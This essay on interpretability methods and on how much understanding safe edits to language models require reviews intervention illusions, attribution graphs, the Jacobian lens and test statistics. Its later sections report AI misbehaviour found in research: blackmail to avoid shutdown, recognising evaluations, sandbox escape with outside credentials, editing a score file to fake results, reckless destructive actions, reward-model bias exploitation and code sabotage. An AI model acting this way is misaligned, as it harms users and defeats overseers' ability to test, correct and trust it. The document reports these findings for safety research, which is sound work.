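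Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps are also easy to find in practice. They used the task with two names and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Only the larger models had learned the task. With flexible maps, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent even in untrained models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so they can't have contained the algorithm.

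The maps worked on new texts unless those texts contained names that the researchers hadn't used when fitting the maps. A map that had found a real variable for word order should work with any name. New inputs can therefore expose a false match, but only if they differ from the old ones in a way that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right.

### An intervention that opens a new pathway

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network with three hidden neurons to show how. For an input *x*, the neurons' activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and

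output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3 = *x*.

Neuron 3 carries the input to the output. Neuron 1 also holds the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Now run the network on 1 and copy activations from a run on 5. Copying neuron 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But researchers might instead copy along the direction that combines neurons 1 and 2 equally. The two runs differ by 4 in neuron 1 and by 0 in neuron 2, and the copying spreads this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is

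0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The result is the same as for neuron 3, although the network doesn't normally use this direction. The intervention moved information from a neuron whose output the network doesn't use into one that is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, again using the task with two names. They searched the activations of layer 8's ordinary neurons for a direction that appeared to hold the order of the names. Earlier work had found that these neurons play no significant part in the task. The researchers measured how much an intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average. For comparison, they also searched for a direction in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its output.

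| Activations copied from the other text | Reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| All of layer 8's ordinary neurons | −8% |
| One direction in those neurons | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that has no effect | 127.5% |

Copying one direction in layer 8 had a large effect, but copying all of the layer's neurons, which includes that direction, had almost none. The direction therefore works only when the rest of the layer is left unchanged, a combination that doesn't occur when the model runs normally. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when the researchers removed the part of it that the rest of the model doesn't use, as it should if it represents a variable the model uses.

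This may also explain why ROME succeeds in the wrong layers. Makelov and colleagues show that copying along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. Such an edit can create a new pathway through a layer that doesn't store the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They apply the same check to neuron 3, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they remove the part of neuron 3's direction that has no effect on the output, copying gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject the right answer too.

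We get that figure only if we leave the shortened direction at less than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for copying along a direction requires, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction then also gives 5. In a network with only one output, the check gives the same result for both directions, so this example doesn't show whether the check works in GPT-2.

The reply makes a stronger argument about the size of the effect in layer 8. Copying along that direction made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2 per cent of the time, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. In their own work they often get much higher figures, such as about 85 per cent for a reasoning task in Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues respond that several parts of a model may contribute to one answer, so a part matters if copying it removes half the preference, even if that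 can't reverse the answer alone.

Both sides accept that an intervention can change the output through activations that don't affect it in a normal run. They disagree about whether such a result is a mistake or a discovery about the network. Someone editing the model mainly needs to know whether the intervention worked this way. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes two precautions, which are to intervene in the residual stream and to choose directions that vary independently of one another instead of those with the largest effect.

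### What rebuilding and proving add

If someone can rebuild a part of a model from its explanation, the explanation includes everything essential to that part's job. The rebuilt part may still do the job differently from the original, as ARC's hand-written network for finding the second-largest number does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Comparing the hand-made curve detectors with the originals on drawn curves tested only behavioural faithfulness. A stricter test would put the hand-made detectors into the original network and check whether the later layers still work.

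A copy can also include too much. Copying every weight would reproduce a network perfectly without explaining it, so an explanation has to be much shorter than the weights. Biologists have a related problem with simulations. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) compares a detailed and a minimal model of the chemical cycle that makes cells divide. Both produce equivalent oscillations. Other measurements fix all but three of the numbers in the minimal model, and few of the possible values for those three give the observed rhythm of about 40 minutes. A model with many adjustable numbers can match the same rhythm in many ways, so a match is weaker evidence that its details are right.

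A false explanation usually fails the proof test because it leads to a guarantee too weak to be useful. If an explanation leads to a strong guarantee through a short calculation, it must contain enough truth about the weights to make that calculation work. But an incomplete explanation can still pass. For example, the cubic proof for the largest-number networks works without explaining why larger numbers get more attention. Passing the test also doesn't show that the explanation can guide an edit.

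### Choosing between explanations that pass

When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers can prefer the better explanation by some further standard. *Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, collects such standards from the philosophy of science and calls them explanatory virtues. It gives most weight to simplicity, to success on new data, and to being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the score

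log(probability of the observations according to *E*) − complexity of *E*.

Suppose we measure both terms in bits, and adding an exception to an explanation of a neuron takes 8 bits. If the exception raises the probability of one observation from 0.1 to 0.9, it gains log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so the score falls. If it does the same for three independent observations, it gains about 9.5 bits and is worth adding. Like ARC's surprise accounting, this score penalises explanations that fit the data only because exceptions keep being added.

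By these standards, most work on circuits is weak at unification, because researchers study one circuit at a time and rarely ask whether the same parts explain several tasks. Calling something a "Donkey Kong transistor" has the same weakness, because it explains only one game, while a theory of which transistors add numbers explains all three.

Simplicity doesn't always single out one explanation, however. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, several circuits tied for smallest, and they question whether one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a quite different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where a symmetry of the model swaps the two simplest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can favor either one. Checking that an explanation is the simplest can also take a lot of computation. *Same behavior, different mechanism*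 (2026) points out that one example is enough to prove that some small circuit suffices, but proving that no smaller one does requires ruling out all the smaller ones.

Another response is to limit how complicated the maps may be. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps tracked the model's progress during training much more closely than flexible maps did, which suggests that the linear maps were detecting something the model had learned. But some features may not lie along a direction, and a linear map would miss them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may compute part of the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be and advise choosing case by case.

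Researchers can also accept several explanations if each one predicts the network's behavior and helps control it. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same motion. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers say what they want the explanation for.

This reply seems the most useful one for changing weights by hand, but only if "control" includes edits that nobody has tried yet. The two explanations of the XOR network with two halves predict the same outputs, and both are poor guides to editing it. If two explanations predicted the same result for every edit an editor might make, the editor wouldn't need to choose between them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* suggests that such agreement may be rare. It constructs pairs of systems with the same behavior, and in every pair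 some internal recording or intervention distinguishes the two.

### The combination that is hardest to pass by accident

Where a proof is possible, the hardest single test for a false explanation to pass is whether it can be used to prove a strong guarantee with little computation. For anything as large as a language model, the best available evidence comes from correctly predicting the effects of an edit. Before running the edited model, researchers finalize the explanation, choose the edit, and write down what they expect to change and to stay the same on inputs they haven't used.

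An edit that works is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction of its side effects. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, edits to five of 24 randomly chosen attention heads worked, so a wrong guess about the location would have succeeded about 21 per cent of the time. If someone also had to predict which of ten other abilities would change, and each were equally likely to change or not, a guess would get all ten right once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. In practice most abilities may stay the same, so someone who always predicts "no change" could do well without understanding anything. The most informative prediction is therefore of a specific side effect that nobody would expect without the explanation.

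The explanation of the largest-number networks predicts on paper that, after the edit to find the smallest number, the network could fail when the answer is 6 or less. An explanation that only identified weights with some influence on the answer wouldn't give that range.

Controls can rule out other reasons why an explanation passes a test. *MechRL* (2026), which uses AI agents to search for circuits, checks whether a circuit contains the parts that people had already identified, whether the behaviour collapses when the circuit is removed, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails. The last check is needed because keeping enough of a network may preserve the behaviour whichever parts are kept. Testing with different kinds of ablation, and with inputs that differ in ways that supposedly don't matter, would guard against the other errors described above.

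Adding a reconstruction test makes the combination even harder to pass. A second person, who hasn't seen the weights, rebuilds the part of the network from the written explanation. The researchers put this copy into the network and make the same edits to the copy and the original. A copy that works by a different mechanism may give the same outputs at first, but it is unlikely to fail in the same way as the original after several different edits.

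In the seven cases, nobody has reported this full combination for a trained language model. The formula for ROME's edits comes closest on prediction and intervention. It gives an edit's side effects on other subjects in advance, but only for the output of the edited layer.

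## How much understanding a safe change requires

Nobody has explained part of a trained language model well enough to pass that combination of tests. But developers routinely change language models, usually by fine-tuning, so either they take a large risk each time or a change can be safe without a full explanation.

Suppose a model gives medical advice, and its developer edits the weights so that it stops recommending a drug that regulators have withdrawn. Someone who calls this edit safe is making three claims:

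- The model no longer recommends the drug.
- The edit changed nothing else that matters.
- Both of these also hold for questions that nobody has tried.

### What testing can support

Testing can give good evidence that the model no longer recommends the drug. The developer can ask about it in hundreds of ways and let the model write complete answers, as Yang and colleagues did when they tested edited facts under realistic conditions.

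Testing whether anything else changed is harder. The developer can ask the original and changed models the same questions and check the answers that differ, without having to write down the right answer to every question. But this only reveals side effects on the questions in the test. For example, tests of coherence and general knowledge did not indicate how much Tang and colleagues' steering had changed the models' refusals.

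For questions that nobody has tried, the developer can use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose the edited model fails on a share *p* of the questions users ask. If the developer tests *N* questions drawn independently and at random from the same source, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^N. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

(1 − *p*)^N = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*,

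because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. A model that failed more often than that would get through all 3,000 tests less than one time in twenty.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
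| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. If the developer wrote 30 questions and reworded each one a hundred times, the result is closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10 per cent. If 1 per cent of the questions in real use are in a language the tests left out, and the model fails on half of them, the overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent, five times the bound. More tests in the other languages would not reveal this. People who deliberately look for inputs that make the model fail are an even harder problem, because they can use one such input as often as they like.

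Recent models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

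*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model never threatened blackmail in the original test, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional". Switching them off may have had other effects too, but the result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that the situation was staged. A developer could have run the original test 3,000 times without a failure and still known little about how the model behaves when it takes the situation to be real.

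### What knowledge of the mechanism could add

Knowing where an edit acts can extend a test result to inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a developer changes only the output weights of one ReLU neuron. When the neuron outputs 0, the model multiplies those weights by 0, so the edit can't change the answer on any text where the neuron stays at 0, including texts nobody has tested.

Suppose the neuron is active on one question in 10,000. A random set of 3,000 questions would probably include none of these, so a clean result would say almost nothing about the edit. The developer could instead collect 3,000 questions that do activate the neuron. If the edited model passes them all, it fails on at most 0.1 per cent of such questions, and its overall rate of new failures is at most

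1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million,

or 10 failures in 100 million uses. Someone would have to run about 30 million questions through the model to find the 3,000, but would only have to judge the answers to those 3,000.

This calculation requires very little understanding of the model, because it uses one fact about the edit and doesn't depend on what the neuron represents. But few edits are this limited. The MIT repair of Qwen changed 131,072 weights, and many language models use smoother functions than the ReLU, so their neurons are seldom exactly at 0. The calculation also requires finding inputs that activate the neuron. If nobody can produce a danger in a test, as in ARC's example of three rare conditions occurring together, the estimate would have to come from the explanation alone.

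Fine-tuning involves the same three claims, and it usually offers no such shortcut because it can change every weight. In emergent misalignment, the claim that nothing else changed is false. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a less obvious case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, although the team had expected them to be active only where the biases were relevant. Training had apparently tied the goal of exploiting the biases to the assistant's character in general.

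It would therefore be inconsistent to require an explanation before every direct edit but accept fine-tuning after a round of tests. Developers' much greater experience with fine-tuning is a reason to trust it somewhat more, but that experience is mostly with side effects that somebody noticed.

### Tracing how a model reaches one answer

Lindsey and colleagues also provide one of the clearest measures of how much people can explain in a large model. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was offering to customers at the time, by drawing attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps between one prompt and the model's answer. Making one involves four steps:

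1. The researchers replace the model's ordinary neurons with 30 million features that they have trained to imitate them. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
2. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer, and remove those that contribute little.
3. They group features with related meanings by hand.
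4. They suppress or exchange these groups in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so an editor who changed only the path through Texas could leave the direct path in place, as with the two halves of the invented XOR network.

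The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, a graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It doesn't explain why attention selects the tokens it does, and nobody can interpret the error nodes. A graph also covers only one prompt, but an edit to the weights affects every prompt that uses them.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues write that a search that finds no problem would be only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a dangerous mechanism at 10 per cent, and the method would find it a quarter of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is still

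(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7 per cent.

If the method found such mechanisms 90 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about 1.1 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because the share of prompts that yield insight isn't a detection rate.

Counting features gives a figure lower than a quarter. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts.

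### Reading the words a model is ready to use

In 2026 Anthropic researchers published a cheaper method that doesn't trace mechanisms. It looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a grid of derivatives. The researchers calculate how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the last layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts to get a grid *J* for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then computes

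word scores = *U* *J* *h*,

where *h* stands for the activations and *U* is the grid that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token. The tokens with the highest scores form a readable list.

When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears on the list, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

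Anthropic also reports that replacing "France" with "China" in these patterns changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. ROME's edits often fail to produce such consistent changes. But when researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Patterns like these could therefore help someone change what a model reasons about without changing what it does automatically. The replacements change activations while the model runs, so an editor would still have to find the weights that produce those activations.

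The patterns make up a small part of the model's activity. Typically about 25 are active at once, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explain. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that need several steps fell to near zero. The 10 per cent figure doesn't measure how much the researchers can explain, because they don't know what causes a concept to enter this set. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

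The researchers don't claim that monitoring these patterns would be enough to catch a misaligned model. A harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might run automatically, as the Spanish did. The lens can also miss a plan whose main concept doesn't correspond to a single token.

The researchers did use their account to change a model, but by training it rather than by hand. They taught it what to say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, but never trained it on the task itself. It then behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted. Switching off 63 of the related words raised the trained model's score on a deception test from 0.05 to 0.23, undoing part of the improvement. The researchers could therefore partly explain why the training worked, which most developers can't do after fine-tuning.

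### How Anthropic uses this evidence before a release

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests it ran before release. In these cards and related reports, interpretability is one kind of evidence among several. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Help Net Security lists interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

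In one test, Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Over so many tasks, a drop that large can't be due to chance, so it is strong evidence that behaviour in such tests changed. But the newer model more often suspects that it is being tested, so its behaviour in real use may not have changed as much.

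Interpretability can help when a model's own text doesn't make clear what happened. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The Jacobian lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. That makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, so more training on the rules might not help. In both cases, researchers used interpretability to diagnose a trained model, not to calculate new weights.

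The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines such evidence to argue that severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in all situations is "very unlikely". It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training actually used, and an assessment of the finished models. Two of these four lines of evidence support only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies on the same report when it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

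Weak evidence can add up to a strong case if the pieces fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks misses a dangerous model half the time. If the checks fail independently, all four miss it one time in 16, but if they fail for the same reason, all four miss it half the time. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this kind of concern about an earlier model. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and most of the evaluators come from the same model family, so they may share its assumptions. Evidence from activations is valuable even if it is incomplete, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

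### How much to aim for

The most ambitious aim is to understand every piece of a model. Amodei describes Chris Olah, who worked on the curve detectors and later co-founded Anthropic, as one of the first to attempt this systematically. The best argument for it is that nobody knows beforehand which piece will matter. Lindsey and colleagues, whose team includes Olah, argue that training can produce mechanisms nobody anticipates, and that guessing them will get harder as models become more capable. The goal that was active in every conversation is an example, because a researcher who looked for it only in relevant ones would have missed how general it was. Kästner and Crook also argue that safety requires understanding how the whole system functions, and that studying its parts separately doesn't provide this.

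ARC wants explanations that are just as complete, but for an algorithm to use. Its strongest argument is that some failures are too rare for any feasible number of tests to find. Both programmes remain far from their goal. ARC hasn't explained even a network with 432 weights, and Lindsey and colleagues found that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe a model faithfully.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott say they think this complexity can't be avoided. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't forecast by following each molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. Any explanation that short has to leave out exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. As an example of the field's poor record, they cite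 DeepMind researchers who spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The parts the researchers identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. *The limited upside of interpretability* adds that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent's behaviour is generally to run it in its real environment.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns across many neurons for traits such as honesty. The persona directions are patterns of this kind, and their side effects on refusals surprised the researchers who used them, so working at a higher level doesn't eliminate exceptions. The argument about terabytes is also weaker for a single edit than for a whole model. In the example with one neuron, a short, exact statement covered everything the edit couldn't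 affect. But what happens when the neuron is active may still depend on much of the model, and their objection still applies there. In May 2025, before Anthropic's 2026 work with the Jacobian lens, they judged that interpretability had brought almost no returns.

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but now takes a position between these two. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he doesn't see a realistic world in which people understand enough to give robust guarantees. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, says in summary that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would still be a real help if other techniques fill the gaps.

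In December 2025 his team recommended in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a safety problem, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or steering. They should develop a more complicated method only if those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. The benchmark in which prompting beat steering also supports trying simple methods first.

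The risk of this approach is that researchers stop looking for anything that doesn't improve results on a proxy task. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work on mechanisms then competes with easier methods that never had to explain anything, and researchers keep whatever improves the measurement. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Both objections are fair for the field as a whole, but they matter less to a developer who has to decide about one edit this month. A useful proxy task for that developer would be predicting the side effects of edits on inputs that weren't used to choose those edits.

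Timing is another reason to accept partial understanding for now. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that interpretability was in a race with model capability. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, by 2030 to 2035, but thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, so he asked for more research, transparency rules, and export controls on chips to gain time. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, but its researchers' caution about the Jacobian lens suggests that much remains to be done. If Amodei's dates are right, people will be changing very capable models for at least three years before they have the tools he wants,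 so they need a standard they can apply without those tools.

### Stakes, and whether a change can be undone

One plausible standard is that a change needs more understanding when the stakes are higher, and less when someone can undo it. A simple formula shows the reasoning:

expected harm = failure rate × uses before someone undoes the change × harm per failure.

Suppose a model is used a million times a day, and an edit has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, so its failure rate could still be 0.1 per cent. If the edit was meant to produce American spelling and the developer restores the old weights after a day, at most about 1,000 words will have appeared in British spelling. The developer can accept that risk without understanding the model. If the edit concerned the withdrawn drug, up to 1,000 people could have received dangerous advice, and restoring the weights wouldn't undo what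 they did with it. The standard should therefore depend on whether someone can reverse the harm, not only the edit. Anthropic similarly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately in its August report.

A developer can undo a change only after noticing that something is wrong. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses and users report one failure in 100, a million uses produce about 100 failures and one report. Users might never report subtle sabotage. Even partial understanding can help a lot in noticing such problems. When researchers tested the Jacobian lens on a model that others had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "fraud" and "secretly" even on ordinary requests where the output looked unremarkable. A monitor that catches such signs only some of the time can still greatly reduce the number of uses before someone restores the old weights. Restoring them doesn't solve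 the problem if the developer has already published the changed weights, because other people will keep their copies.

The stakes can also be much higher than the purpose of a change suggests. For example, training GPT-4o on bad car advice led it to recommend robbing a bank. A developer should therefore judge the stakes by what the model can do and what people rely on it for, even if the edit concerns something minor.

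Higher stakes require stronger evidence or tighter limits, and understanding is only one source of evidence. The developer of the medical model could have a pharmacist confirm every recommendation, which would reduce the harm per failure without requiring anyone to understand the model's weights. Without this check, the developer would need to show that dangerous failures are rarer than 3,000 tests can establish, on questions that may differ from those tested. Current methods can't show that for an ordinary edit to a large language model, so the developer shouldn't let the edited model give this advice unsupervised.
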